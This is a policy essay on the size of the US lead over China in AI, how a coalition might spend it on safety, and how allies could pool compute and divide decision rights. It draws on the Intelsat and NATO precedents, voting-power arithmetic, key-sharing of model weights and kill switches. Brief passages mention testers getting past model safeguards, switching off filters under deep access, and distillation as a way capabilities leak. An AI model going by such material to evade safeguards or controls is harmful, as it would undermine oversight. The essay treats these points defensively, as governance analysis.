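Anthropic hopes that tighter controls on chips and distillation will give the United States a lead over China of 12 to 24 months. Most 2026 measurements put the current lead at four to nine months. Whether either lead is enough depends on what the coalition wants to do with the time.

### How large the lead is now

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, has published its method in the most detail. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had evaluated by then, and placed the model about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI 2026).

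CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations, treating each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ. The model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent. CAISI estimates every θ and δ from the test results, then looks for when American models had the same ability as the Chinese one. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

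DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only two months, because DeepSeek used different tests. On one mathematics competition, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. A developer can train its model on published tests, deliberately or by accident, so the private test is better evidence. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants the US to be ahead, but CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results.

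The UK AI Security Institute measured only hacking ability, for models whose weights anyone can download. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, quotes the institute's finding that the best of these models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer on extended simulated attacks than on separate small tasks. Estimates of hacking ability can also rest on very little data, as when CAISI based its cyber score for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

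Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The late-November article suggests that the new restrictions on rented chips and distillation could widen the gap to nine months. Amodei wrote that month that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

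Other comparisons use test scores instead of months. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that in October Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 per cent, based on one benchmark on which a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and an Anthropic model scored 83.4. In November, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model 47 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. A percentage like Bloomberg's is hard to convert into time, because the last few points on a test may take a developer a week or a year.

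The apparent size of the American lead also depends on the date of the comparison. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, because American companies had released better models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after Kimi K3 did. The lead looks smallest just after a Chinese release and largest just before the next one, so a government should not change its policy because of one launch.

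All the estimates in months are based on when companies released their models, but a coalition needs to know when each side first had them. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, so for several months its private lead was longer than the public one. Chinese companies may also be holding models back. Anthropic thinks they increasingly keep their best work proprietary, and tests of downloadable models would miss that.

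### From chips to months

America's advantage in chips suggests that its lead should be at least twice as long as the measured one. The 11-fold advantage forecast under tighter controls would be worth about 21 months if training compute grows four-fold a year. With five-fold growth, it would be worth ln 11 / ln 5 ≈ 1.5 years, or 18 months, which is the middle of Anthropic's range.

This is partly because developers trained most of these models before the tighter controls existed. American companies also divide their chips among themselves and use many of them to serve customers.

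Better methods shorten the lead as well. Suppose new techniques triple what developers get out of each chip every year, and both sides learn them. China's effective compute then grows 15-fold a year (5 × 3), so it reaches America's present level much sooner.

| Assumption | Calculation | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Each country puts all its compute into one run | ln 11 / ln 5 | 18 months |
| America divides its compute among four companies; China does not | ln 2.75 / ln 5 | 7.5 months |
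| Both sides also get three times as much from each chip every year | ln 11 / ln 15 | 11 months |
| America divides its compute, and both sides improve their methods | ln 2.75 / ln 15 | 4.5 months |
| Controls hold China's growth to three-fold a year | ln 11 / ln 3 | 26 months |

The second and fourth rows are close to what the testers found. This is only weak evidence for the assumptions behind those rows, because other assumptions would produce the same result. For example, a rival that distils American models could close the gap without more chips.

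America's lead is the time China needs to reach America's present level, so it depends heavily on China's growth, as the last row shows. Doubling America's advantage from 11-fold to 22-fold would lengthen the 18-month lead by only five months, while slowing China's growth from five-fold to three-fold a year would lengthen it by eight. Under the simple formula, an eight-month lead needs about a three-fold advantage and a 24-month lead needs a 25-fold one.

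In the 2028 essay, Anthropic describes two futures that differ mainly in how well the controls work. In the first, governments have closed the loopholes, and China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up for this by adopting AI faster in its economy and army and by selling cheap data centres abroad. Anthropic gives no calculation for the 12-to-24-month lead.

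### Two ways to spend the same months

If the coalition gets a 12-month lead, it could stop training more capable models for a year and study the ones it has, but China would catch up and the coalition would have no lead left to bargain with. It could instead keep building and use its better models to gain military, economic and diplomatic power over its rivals, though it would then reach the dangerous systems no better prepared than before. It could also divide the year, with nine months for safety and three held back for negotiation, but each month used for safety reduces the lead it can bargain with.

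Better protection for model weights both keeps a dangerous system away from terrorists and stops a rival from stealing the lead. A company can also keep using its existing models for defence while it delays the next one. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month with access to Mythos Preview than in all of 2025.

A pause by the coalition does not stop anyone outside it. If the coalition halts just short of a dangerous capability and China is eight months behind, China reaches the same point about eight months later. The lead is therefore the most time the coalition can gain by itself. In practice it would want to pause for less than its full lead, because it cannot measure the lead exactly. If the best estimate is eight months but the lead could be as short as four, a cautious government will not pause for six.

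The pause might use up less of the lead than this suggests if Chinese companies depend heavily on distillation, because slowing the leader would then slow the follower too. But a government that guessed wrong about this would find out only after it had fallen behind.

A coalition needs a lead at least as long as the safety work it wants to do. Amodei asks for a year or two. A lead at the top of Anthropic's hoped-for range would just cover that, leaving no time for bargaining or mistakes. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He concludes that America probably needs an agreement with China, because America's lead is nowhere near that long.

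### Why a narrow lead is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known model of this problem. In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and if it is unsafe, every team suffers the disaster.

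A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins safely. When *e* is 1, it considers another team's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level. Winning this way is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower will therefore take the risk if *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can choose a safety level up to Δ/*e* without giving the follower a reason to do this, and if its lead is at least *e*, it can be completely safe.

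The model has no unit of time, so the months used here are only illustrative. Suppose that full safety would take 24 months and the coalition is eight months ahead, so that Δ is one third. If its rival's enmity is 1, the coalition can take only a third of the precautions, and the chance of disaster is 67 per cent. If enmity is one half, the chance falls to 33 per cent. If enmity is one third, the coalition can be completely safe with the same eight-month lead.

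How much of its lead the coalition can spend on safety depends on *e*, how badly its rival wants to avoid losing. A coalition that talks about permanent dominance raises *e* and makes its own lead less useful for safety work. A believable promise to share the benefits lowers *e*. Amodei's September essay was poorly received in this respect. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his plan an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

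Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that information can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, and 67 per cent if both teams know both capabilities. A team that does not know where it stands is more careful because it would be giving up safety for an uncertain gain. Two teams that know they are level keep cutting safety to get ahead of each other until almost none is left.

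The result is a reason to worry about a public ranking of AI models in a close race with no agreement. It does not show that governments should stop measuring the lead, because the teams in the model cannot make agreements or inspect one another, and a joint slowdown would need inspections.

The model also gives the whole prize to whoever finishes first. If coming second by eight months is tolerable, the follower has much less reason to gamble. The incentive to gamble therefore depends heavily on whether an AI lead can be decisive and whether governments believe it can.

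### Can a lead become decisive?

The best argument that a modest lead can be enough is that AI speeds up AI research. Amodei says this has been happening since about the summer of 2026. Suppose the leader reaches the point where AI triples its research speed, and the follower is eight months behind. By the time the follower reaches the same point, the leader has made as much progress as would have taken 24 months at the old speed, so the modest lead has become a very large difference in what the two sides' models can do.

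But the follower's research now speeds up as well. If nothing gets in its way, it will still reach the leader's position eight months later, even though the gap in capability has tripled. The lead lasts only if the follower can't repeat what the leader did, perhaps because it has too few chips. Anthropic argues that this is the case, because finding better methods takes many experiments and experiments take compute. If the follower can repeat it, the leader is much stronger only for a limited period and has to decide how to use that time.

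The military case for a lead is strongest in software. Anthropic expects armies to start using new abilities in hacking, targeting and drone swarm control within weeks of getting them. A state that found its rival's software flaws a year before the rival did could do a great deal of damage, or threaten to. Many other military uses would take longer. An AI might design a better missile defence in an afternoon, but people would still have to build the interceptors, test them and train crews. Anthropic accepts a similar point about the economy, where it thinks a country with slightly worse models could come out ahead by adopting them faster.

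Nuclear weapons make a decisive victory harder still. A state with 600 warheads that lost 95 per cent of them in a surprise attack would have 30 left, enough to destroy the attacker's largest cities. The leader would need to find nearly all the warheads and be confident that its plan would work the first time. AI might make that possible, for example by tracking submarines, but a lead of a few months would give little time to build and test such a system.

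A large lead has also not let states get whatever they want. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had atomic bombs. American forces were far better equipped than the Taliban, but left Afghanistan in 2021 after twenty years of war. In both conflicts, the stronger side was unwilling to use all the force it had. A coalition of democracies would probably be just as unwilling to attack China over its AI programme.

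A lead of less than a year is more likely to give the leader a better bargaining position, particularly in cyber conflict, than a decisive advantage. It cannot be ruled out that superintelligence, unlike any earlier weapon, could disarm a rival without killing anybody. But the leader's AI would have to be both extraordinarily capable and under control, and a leader that raced to build it would have used little of its lead to work on control. Even a false belief that the lead will be decisive is dangerous, because it could persuade a rival that is behind to turn to sabotage.

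### Has anyone spent a lead?

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* is the clearest request so far to use a lead for safety. He proposes that companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. He says this does not mean halting training. He wants companies in democracies to agree on limits first and governments to also attempt an agreement with authoritarian states, though he says these steps need not happen strictly in order.

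According to The Indian Express, he also argues that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice America's lead and must not let China overtake. Both conditions can hold if China slows down too, or if controls on chips and distillation lengthen the lead by as much as the slowdown uses up. Otherwise, a slowdown of a year or two would last longer than the lead.

Anthropic has accepted some delays on its own. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei said in October 2026 that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. In November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, and that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. He wants a law requiring every frontier company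 to wait 60 to 90 days.

In Lifland's model, the six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The 14-day wait does more, because it keeps each new model out of the research that produces the next. If Anthropic kept to it throughout, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, if it applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay that milestone by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain, but even the largest is less than half the minimum of one year that Amodei wants.

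Outsiders also cannot easily verify the six-week delay. Tech Trenches, a sceptical blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had simply moved its chips to a later stage of training, as it might have done anyway. But Anthropic had already reported a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, which is some evidence for its account because a false statement there would carry legal risk.

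The delay was partly to improve the security of Anthropic's weights, which protects its lead as well as the public. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay therefore sets Anthropic back significantly against OpenAI or Google if they do not slow down as well. It slows the frontier as a whole much less, since a competitor can release the next advance instead.

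No government has yet spent any of the coalition's lead over China on safety. According to Alberto, Trump rejected Amodei's slowdown on the grounds that whoever wins in AI wins. Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", as he wrote in his November essay. Lifland would have America pause AI research first, to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This plan would spend part of the lead before China had agreed to anything, and it would need a president willing to take that risk.

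## Pooling resources and dividing decision rights

Currently, the American president and a few American companies decide whether to give up some of their lead in AI to allow more time for safety work. Allied governments can comment, but they own few of the chips and almost none of the leading models. To change that, coalition members have to agree on what each will contribute and how much say each will get in return.

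### Four ways to pool

The loosest arrangement leaves AI development with private companies while governments agree on common rules, as O'Keefe and Amodei propose. Each company keeps its chips, staff and model weights, and has to obey only the governments of countries where it operates. If the members agreed to limit the size of training runs, the US government would have to enforce the limit on American companies. A partner that thought the enforcement too lax could do little except object.

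In a network of national laboratories, like Bengio's, each country's laboratory has its own computers, researchers and models. No member can switch off another's laboratory, but the members pay for the same work several times over and may never assemble enough chips for one very large training run. In November 2025, France and Germany announced a Frontier AI Initiative backed by 30 leading researchers. ECFR suggests that middle powers could link such initiatives as the basis of a "CERN for AI".

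A public-private partnership is a tighter arrangement, in which governments jointly finance a project and hire a company to do the work, as in Belfield's plan. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, tentatively proposes a similar partnership. A new international organisation would contract the work to a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but own the resulting models. Members would stop training frontier models for AI research anywhere else. The governments would not need to recruit their own researchers, but they would have to supervise a contractor that understood the technology much better than they did.

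The tightest form of pooling is a single joint laboratory modeled on CERN, which European governments founded near Geneva in 1954. CERN owns its accelerators and employs the staff who run them.

| Form | Who owns the chips | Who employs the staff | Who holds the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated national rules | Private companies | Private companies | Each company |
| Network of national laboratories | Each laboratory or its government | Each laboratory | Each laboratory |
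| Public-private partnership | The partnership, or companies under contract to it | Mostly the contractor | The partnership, if the contract gives it ownership |
| Joint laboratory | The laboratory, on behalf of all members | The laboratory | The laboratory |

CERN appeals to AI strategists because of its finances. As Belfield explains, particle accelerators became too expensive first for individual universities and then for small countries, and frontier AI is following the same pattern. But CERN's rules would not suit a coalition trying to stay ahead of China. Its convention forbids military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. Each member state also has one vote in the council, although Germany pays about a fifth of the members' contributions and some members pay less than one per cent. A joint laboratory with equal votes would suit a group of middle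 powers, or safety research that everyone wanted to publish, but the United States is unlikely to put its best models under such a council's control.

### What the members can contribute

The research group Epoch AI surveyed the world's large AI computing clusters in 2025 and found that about 75 per cent of their performance was in the United States, 15 per cent in China and 10 per cent elsewhere. The exact shares are uncertain because the survey covered only a minority of the world's AI chips, but the combined 90 per cent for the United States and China matches ECFR's estimate.

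With China left out, the United States has about 88 per cent of the rest (75 ÷ 85). If eight allies had all of the other 12 per cent, they would average 1.5 per cent each, but some of it belongs to countries outside any likely coalition. New construction will not change this quickly. Belfield thinks the largest training run of 2030 might need tens of millions of chips as powerful as the H100. A European gigafactory with 100,000 chips would supply at most one per cent of that.

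America's allies could contribute a much larger share of a coalition's money than of its compute. Forethought proposes nine founding members: the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The eight other than the United States have a combined economy about two-thirds the size of America's. Their share of the votes would therefore depend heavily on whether the coalition allocated votes by economic size, compute or something else.

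| Basis for voting | United States | The other eight together |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute | At least 88% | At most 12% |
| Size of economy | About 60% | About 40% |
| One vote per state | 11% | 89% |

None of these measures counts ASML's machines as a Dutch contribution. A state that controls a chokepoint might do better to negotiate a specific right, such as a veto over releasing model weights, than to accept a percentage based on its compute or economy.

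### Five decisions to allot

A coalition with a shared project has to decide who can start a large training run, release a model, allow armed forces to use it, admit a new member, or halt the project. Using the same voting rule for all five decisions would be a mistake, because a deadlock has a different effect in each case.

A high voting threshold helps prevent a reckless start to a training run, but it can also delay a run the members want and make an emergency stop harder, because a run continues until enough members agree to stop it. Members who mainly fear an accident should require many votes to start a run and few to stop one, while members who mainly fear China will prefer the reverse.

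Members also need separate rules for offering a model on a company's servers and for releasing its weights, because a company can cut off customers but cannot recall weights that have been downloaded. They would need to agree beforehand on what their forces may do with a model, since the question may come up during an attack, when there is no time to convene a council. Admitting a state usually reduces every other member's share of the votes and gives spies another place to look for secrets, but refusing it may lead a useful ally to side with China.

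### What Intelsat did

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes copying Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States could have built that network alone, but the Kennedy administration wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private monopoly serving only rich countries.

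In August 1962, Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company with three presidential appointees on its fifteen-member board. Two years later, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed an interim agreement founding Intelsat. The first satellite went up in April 1965, and the network had global coverage by 1969.

Each member's share of ownership and votes matched its share of the satellites' cost. COMSAT managed the system under a committee of members and hired contractors to build it. Contracts went to the best bid, and when bids were equally good, the committee tried to spread the work among members in proportion to their shares.

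The members based those shares on forecasts of international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, which helped the United States because of its calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. According to the annex to the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), America began with 61.0 per cent, Britain with 8.4, and France and West Germany with 6.1 each. Later members could take at most 17 per cent of the total, with everyone else's share shrinking in proportion. This would have reduced the American share to 50.6 per cent, still a narrow majority. Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1 per cent, which looks like a slip. That share would have fallen to 49.9 per cent.

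#### How the allies got a say

The United States could win any ordinary vote alone. On fourteen listed matters, including the type of satellite, budgets, charges and large contracts, it needed another 12.5 percentage points. France and West Germany together fell short with 12.2, but Britain and either one of them had enough.

On some of these matters, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if 60 days passed without a decision. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so the Europeans could delay such a decision, but the United States could eventually pass it without them, with the help of its other allies. Forethought reports that the committee took most of its decisions unanimously in practice. The formal rules still mattered, because everyone knew what would happen if the talks failed.

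#### How the American share fell

The Europeans accepted these terms partly because the interim agreement committed everyone to negotiate a permanent one. All sides expected America's technical lead to shrink, which would put Europe in a stronger position later. The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973 and limited any member of the governing board to 40 per cent of the votes (*Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, United Nations Treaty Series, 1981). COMSAT also lost its job as permanent manager.

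An important measure could pass the new board with the approval of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, regardless of how many votes they held. The United States had 40 per cent of the votes, so it could block the first route alone, but it needed at least three other governors to block the second. Each state had one vote in a separate assembly of governments.

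By July 1996 Intelsat had 139 member countries, and COMSAT still held the largest investment share, at 19 per cent, according to *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (GAO, 1996), a report by Congress's auditors. In 1999 the Senate Commerce Committee described Intelsat as an organisation that the United States "can influence, but not control" (*Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act*).

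America still had considerable power outside Intelsat's boardroom. The Senate bill would have kept Intelsat from selling directly to American customers until it became a private company on terms that promoted competition. If it failed to meet the terms, the United States would have had to withdraw. Congress passed a version of the bill in 2000, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Most observers had already expected it to privatise, so the threat was not the only cause. But the case shows that a country with a small share of the votes can have a lot of leverage if it controls something the organisation needs.

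#### Would the model work for AI?

Intelsat is good evidence that the United States will sometimes share a strategically important project it could pursue alone, and that governments can agree quickly when few of them take part. Forethought argues that allies would have a stronger position in AI than they had in satellites. In 1964 European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they lacked the technology. Today the United States depends on the Netherlands and Taiwan for its best chips.

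Satellites were easier to share than AI in one important respect, because Intelsat could leave out the most dangerous technology and still do its job. Members could freely use most inventions from Intelsat's contracts within the system, but the agreement made an exception for rockets, because the same technology could deliver nuclear warheads. Armed forces also built their own satellites. A joint AI project could not separate out the dangerous technology in this way, because the same model might help a chemist, a hacker and an army.

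Intelsat's interim agreement is also a risky precedent. Forethought's 2026 design would likewise begin with temporary terms, and governments would agree on permanent ones within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's smaller members had good reason to expect a better deal later, but in an AI project the leading member might by then be much stronger and no longer need the smaller members' money or chips, so the smaller members should get their most important safeguards into the first agreement.

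### What a vote is worth

A coalition member with half the votes can have much more or much less than half the power, depending on the threshold for passing a proposal. If one member has 52 per cent of the votes and four partners have 12 per cent each, the large member decides alone under simple majority rule.

The Banzhaf index measures how often a member's vote is decisive. To calculate it, one lists every combination of members that could pass a proposal and marks the members in each whose departure would make the proposal fail. A member's power is the number of times it is marked, divided by the total number of marks for all members.

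If a proposal needs 60 per cent, the large member needs at least one partner to pass it. There are 15 winning combinations: the large member with one partner (four ways), two partners (six), three partners (four) or all four partners (one). The large member is decisive in all 15, while each partner is decisive only in the one case where it is the large member's sole supporter. The large member therefore holds 15 of the 19 decisive positions, or about 79 per cent, and each partner holds one, or about 5 per cent.

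If the threshold is 75 per cent, the large member needs two partners, and 11 combinations of members can pass a proposal. The large member is decisive in all 11. Each of the four partners is decisive in the three that include exactly one other partner. The large member therefore has 11 of the 23 decisive positions, or about 48 per cent.

| Threshold | Partners the large member needs | Its Banzhaf power | Each partner's power |
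|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 60% | 1 | 79% | 5% |
| 75% | 2 | 48% | 13% |
| 85% | 3 | 29% | 18% |
| Unanimity | 4 | 20% | 20% |

The number of partners needed matters more than the exact threshold. Any threshold from 65 to 76 per cent requires two partners, so negotiators would gain nothing by raising it from 67 to 75.

The index also treats every combination as equally likely, which is unrealistic. At a 60 per cent threshold, the large member can make a deal with whichever of its four partners asks for least, and the partners can stop it only if all four refuse. If the four agreed in advance to vote together, the large member would need the whole group, and each side would have half the power. European governments negotiated over Intelsat as a group for this reason.

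Even with 48 per cent of the votes, the large member can veto everything, because its four partners together hold only 48 per cent. The partners can block actions that require a vote, but they cannot make the large member do anything, such as slow down. One solution is to let each training run continue only if the members renew their approval every few months. With a 75 per cent threshold, any three partners could then end a run by voting against renewal.

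### Forethought's voting rules

In its 2026 design, Forethought gives the United States 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founding members 15 per cent between them. It reserves 10 per cent for all countries "in good standing", roughly those that neither train frontier models without permission nor attack members. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would not get votes. Forethought would leave Taiwan out of the founding members to make it easier for China to join.

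Most matters would need only a simple majority of the votes, which the United States would hold on its own. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine). Such decisions include releasing a model, choosing the company that builds it, and limiting the values the company trains into it, so that the model is not loyal to any one country or person.

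| Decision | Forethought's rule | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | Simple majority, under a safety policy that needs two-thirds of the votes | The United States |
| Release a model | Major decision | The United States, or any four other founding members |
| Allow military use | No separate rule; deploying a model is a major decision | The same |
| Admit a member | Open to those who invest and accept the rules; excluding one is a major decision | The same members could block an exclusion |
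| Stop everything | Leaders of all founding members have access to kill switches | Depends on how many must act together |

The requirement for six founding members matters because the United States could hold slightly more than two-thirds of the votes by itself. Until somebody bought the 23 per cent of the equity on offer, only the other 77 per cent could carry votes, and the American 52 per cent would be 67.5 per cent of that. The same would be true if companies bought all the shares on offer. Forethought's draft treaty includes the two-thirds threshold but omits the six-member requirement, so under the draft as written the United States might be able to make even the major decisions alone.

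Forethought expects many of its details to be wrong, and this one would be easy to correct. Letting a simple majority start a training run is harder to justify. Forethought wants the project's runs to be perhaps three to ten times as large as they would otherwise be, so that the project is far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. For partners worried about loss of control, starting such a run may be the most important decision.

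### What NATO's allies settled for

NATO has faced a similar problem since the 1950s. The United States has most of the alliance's nuclear weapons, and its allies depend on those weapons for protection but could suffer terribly if America used them badly.

In the early 1960s the United States proposed a Multilateral Force, a fleet that several NATO countries would own and operate together. The best-known version would have had 25 ships with multinational crews, carrying 200 nuclear missiles. The US Navy tested a mixed crew on one of its destroyers. But the United States would have kept a veto over firing the missiles, so its allies would have helped pay for weapons they couldn't use without its consent. West Germany was interested, France was hostile and Britain was reluctant. The Soviet Union and several NATO governments did not want West Germany to have any control over nuclear weapons.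 President Johnson stopped pressing for the plan in late 1964.

Two years later NATO created the Nuclear Planning Group, in which defence ministers discuss nuclear policy and when the alliance might use nuclear weapons. Every member except France takes part. The United States has also promised to consult its allies before using nuclear weapons if time and circumstances allow, but they cannot veto the president's decision. This is a weaker commitment than the Quebec Agreement, in which Britain and America each promised not to use the weapons without the other's consent.

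NATO's Nuclear Planning Group has lasted about sixty years. It gave allies information they had lacked and a chance to influence plans while officials were still writing them. An AI coalition could set up a similar group quickly, without moving any chips. Members could discuss planned training runs, test results and rules for military use, while the United States kept the final decision. They would have more influence over general policy than over decisions made in a crisis, when they might need it most.

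NATO has also used physical controls. When the United States stationed Thor missiles in England from 1959 to 1963, a British officer and an American officer each had to turn a key to launch one. Today some European air forces train to carry American nuclear bombs. The United States controls the codes that arm the bombs and the host government controls the aircraft, so either can prevent such a mission, though the host cannot stop the United States from using its other weapons.

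### If the leading member hosts the data centres

A sceptic could say that the voting arithmetic doesn't matter if the data centres are in Texas and the model's developers are American, because a president who loses a vote can send in federal agents. The June 2026 export controls showed how quickly the US government can cut off access to a model without asking its allies.

The sceptic is right that in the most extreme cases, a treaty might not stop a government that believed superintelligence would give it control of the world. But most decisions have more moderate stakes, and the United States might accept an unwelcome result on those because it would lose its allies' money, researchers and cooperation on chip controls if it openly broke a rule. Officials also have to explain their plans before acting when those plans go to a vote. If partners want protection in the extreme cases too, they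 need control over something physical.

#### Chokepoints

Partners can threaten to withhold chips or chipmaking equipment, but a cutoff would work slowly because it wouldn't affect the chips already in American data centres. If frontier developers need five times as much compute each year, a leading member that lost its supply today would have only a fifth of what it needed a year from now. But if that member were a month away from a decisive breakthrough, the cutoff would come too late. Forethought acknowledges that partners would lose this leverage once America had enough chips to build AGI, or a sufficient chip industry of its own.

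Some versions of the threat would also defeat the coalition's purpose. Forethought lists selling to China among the threats that chokepoint states could make. This might frighten Washington, but carrying it out would shorten the lead that the coalition exists to create.

#### Hosting part of the compute

Forethought would put half of the project's compute in the United States and half in other founding countries. If the United States seized its half and lost the rest, it would be set back by about five months if compute grew five-fold each year (ln 2 / ln 5 ≈ 0.43 years).

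A setback of five months is significant when the lead over China may be only four to nine months. But the partners could cause a setback that long only by acting together. If eight partners hosted equal amounts, each would have one-sixteenth of the total, and losing one would set the project back by about two weeks. The arrangement would also cost more, since electricity is generally cheaper in the United States.

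#### Shared keys

Locating compute abroad does not stop the United States from keeping a copy of the finished model. Forethought therefore suggests encrypting the weights and dividing them among the founding members, if technically feasible, so that nobody can decrypt them unless two-thirds agree.

Cryptographers can already divide a key this way. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each member knows one other point on the line. Any two members can draw the line and read off the key, but one member alone learns nothing about it, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. A more complicated curve can require six members instead of two.

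The weights are harder to protect when the model is in use, because a computer has to decrypt them to run it, and whoever controls the computer may be able to copy them. Specialised chips could keep the weights in a protected area, but the partners would have to trust the American companies that designed the chips or inspect the designs themselves.

Belfield describes a control that would act earlier, by preventing chips from starting a large training run until all the parties had approved it cryptographically. This would be closer to the two keys of the Thor missile. It would need new hardware, which the members would have to install before the crisis in which they wanted to use it.

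#### Kill switches

A kill switch is simpler, but the members have to decide how many of them must act to use it. Suppose there are nine members, and each has a one per cent chance per year of using its switch by mistake or letting a hacker use it. If any one member can shut down the project, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is about 8.6 per cent a year (1 − 0.99^9). If two must act together and their failures are independent, the chance falls to about 0.3 per cent, but one government could no longer stop a project on its own, even if it rightly considered the project dangerous.

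#### Would Washington agree?

Forethought argues that the United States would find the proposal's terms easy to accept because it would still control most decisions. This is true of the voting rules but much less so of the safeguards behind them, which include letting a group of foreign leaders switch off data centres on American soil. It is hard to imagine an American president agreeing to that while the United States thinks it can win without its allies.

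Forethought thinks an agreement is more likely if governments come to believe that superintelligence is close. Allies would then make bigger threats and offer more to join. But the United States would have more to gain from sole control, so it could become less willing to share. Allies would have a better chance if they first agreed on their demands among themselves, as Forethought recommends, and negotiated while the United States still needed their chips and equipment.

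They would have to persuade American security officials as well. Half the data centres would be abroad, nine governments would hold parts of the key, and Chinese spies would have many more people to recruit.

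## Sharing AI secrets with allies while protecting model weights

The danger of espionage is a reason to share little, but allies will expect something in return for their money and lost sales. They can get much of what they want without holding the model weights. The safest thing to share is ordinary use of a model, which the developer can stop at any time. In June 2026 the United States withdrew even this access from its closest allies.

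### From using a model to owning one

| What the coalition shares | What an ally gains | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model on the developer's servers | Help with research, software and cyberdefence | The same help, until the developer closes the account |
| Results of safety tests | Warning of what the model can do and where its safeguards fail | Hints on how to get around the safeguards |
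| Deep access for testers | Its own judgement of the risks | The model's dangerous abilities, while the access lasts |
| Research methods | The knowledge to train better models | The same knowledge, permanently |
| Model weights | A model that no foreign government can switch off | The same model, with safeguards the thief can remove |

An ally can use a model remotely, receiving its answers while the weights stay on the developer's computers. The developer can monitor requests and block suspicious ones. The main way the model's capabilities can still leak is distillation, which means training another model using only the first model's answers.

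Test results are easy to share, but some details help attackers as much as defenders. An ally needs to know that testers got past a model's safeguards and what the model then did. The ally can wait to receive the exact prompts the testers used until the developer has fixed the fault.

Deep access lets testers do things ordinary users cannot, such as switching off the filters that block dangerous answers or examining the model's internal workings. Without it, an ally has to trust the developer's account of what malicious people could do with the model. A spy among the testers could misuse the unfiltered model, but would lose access when the tests ended.

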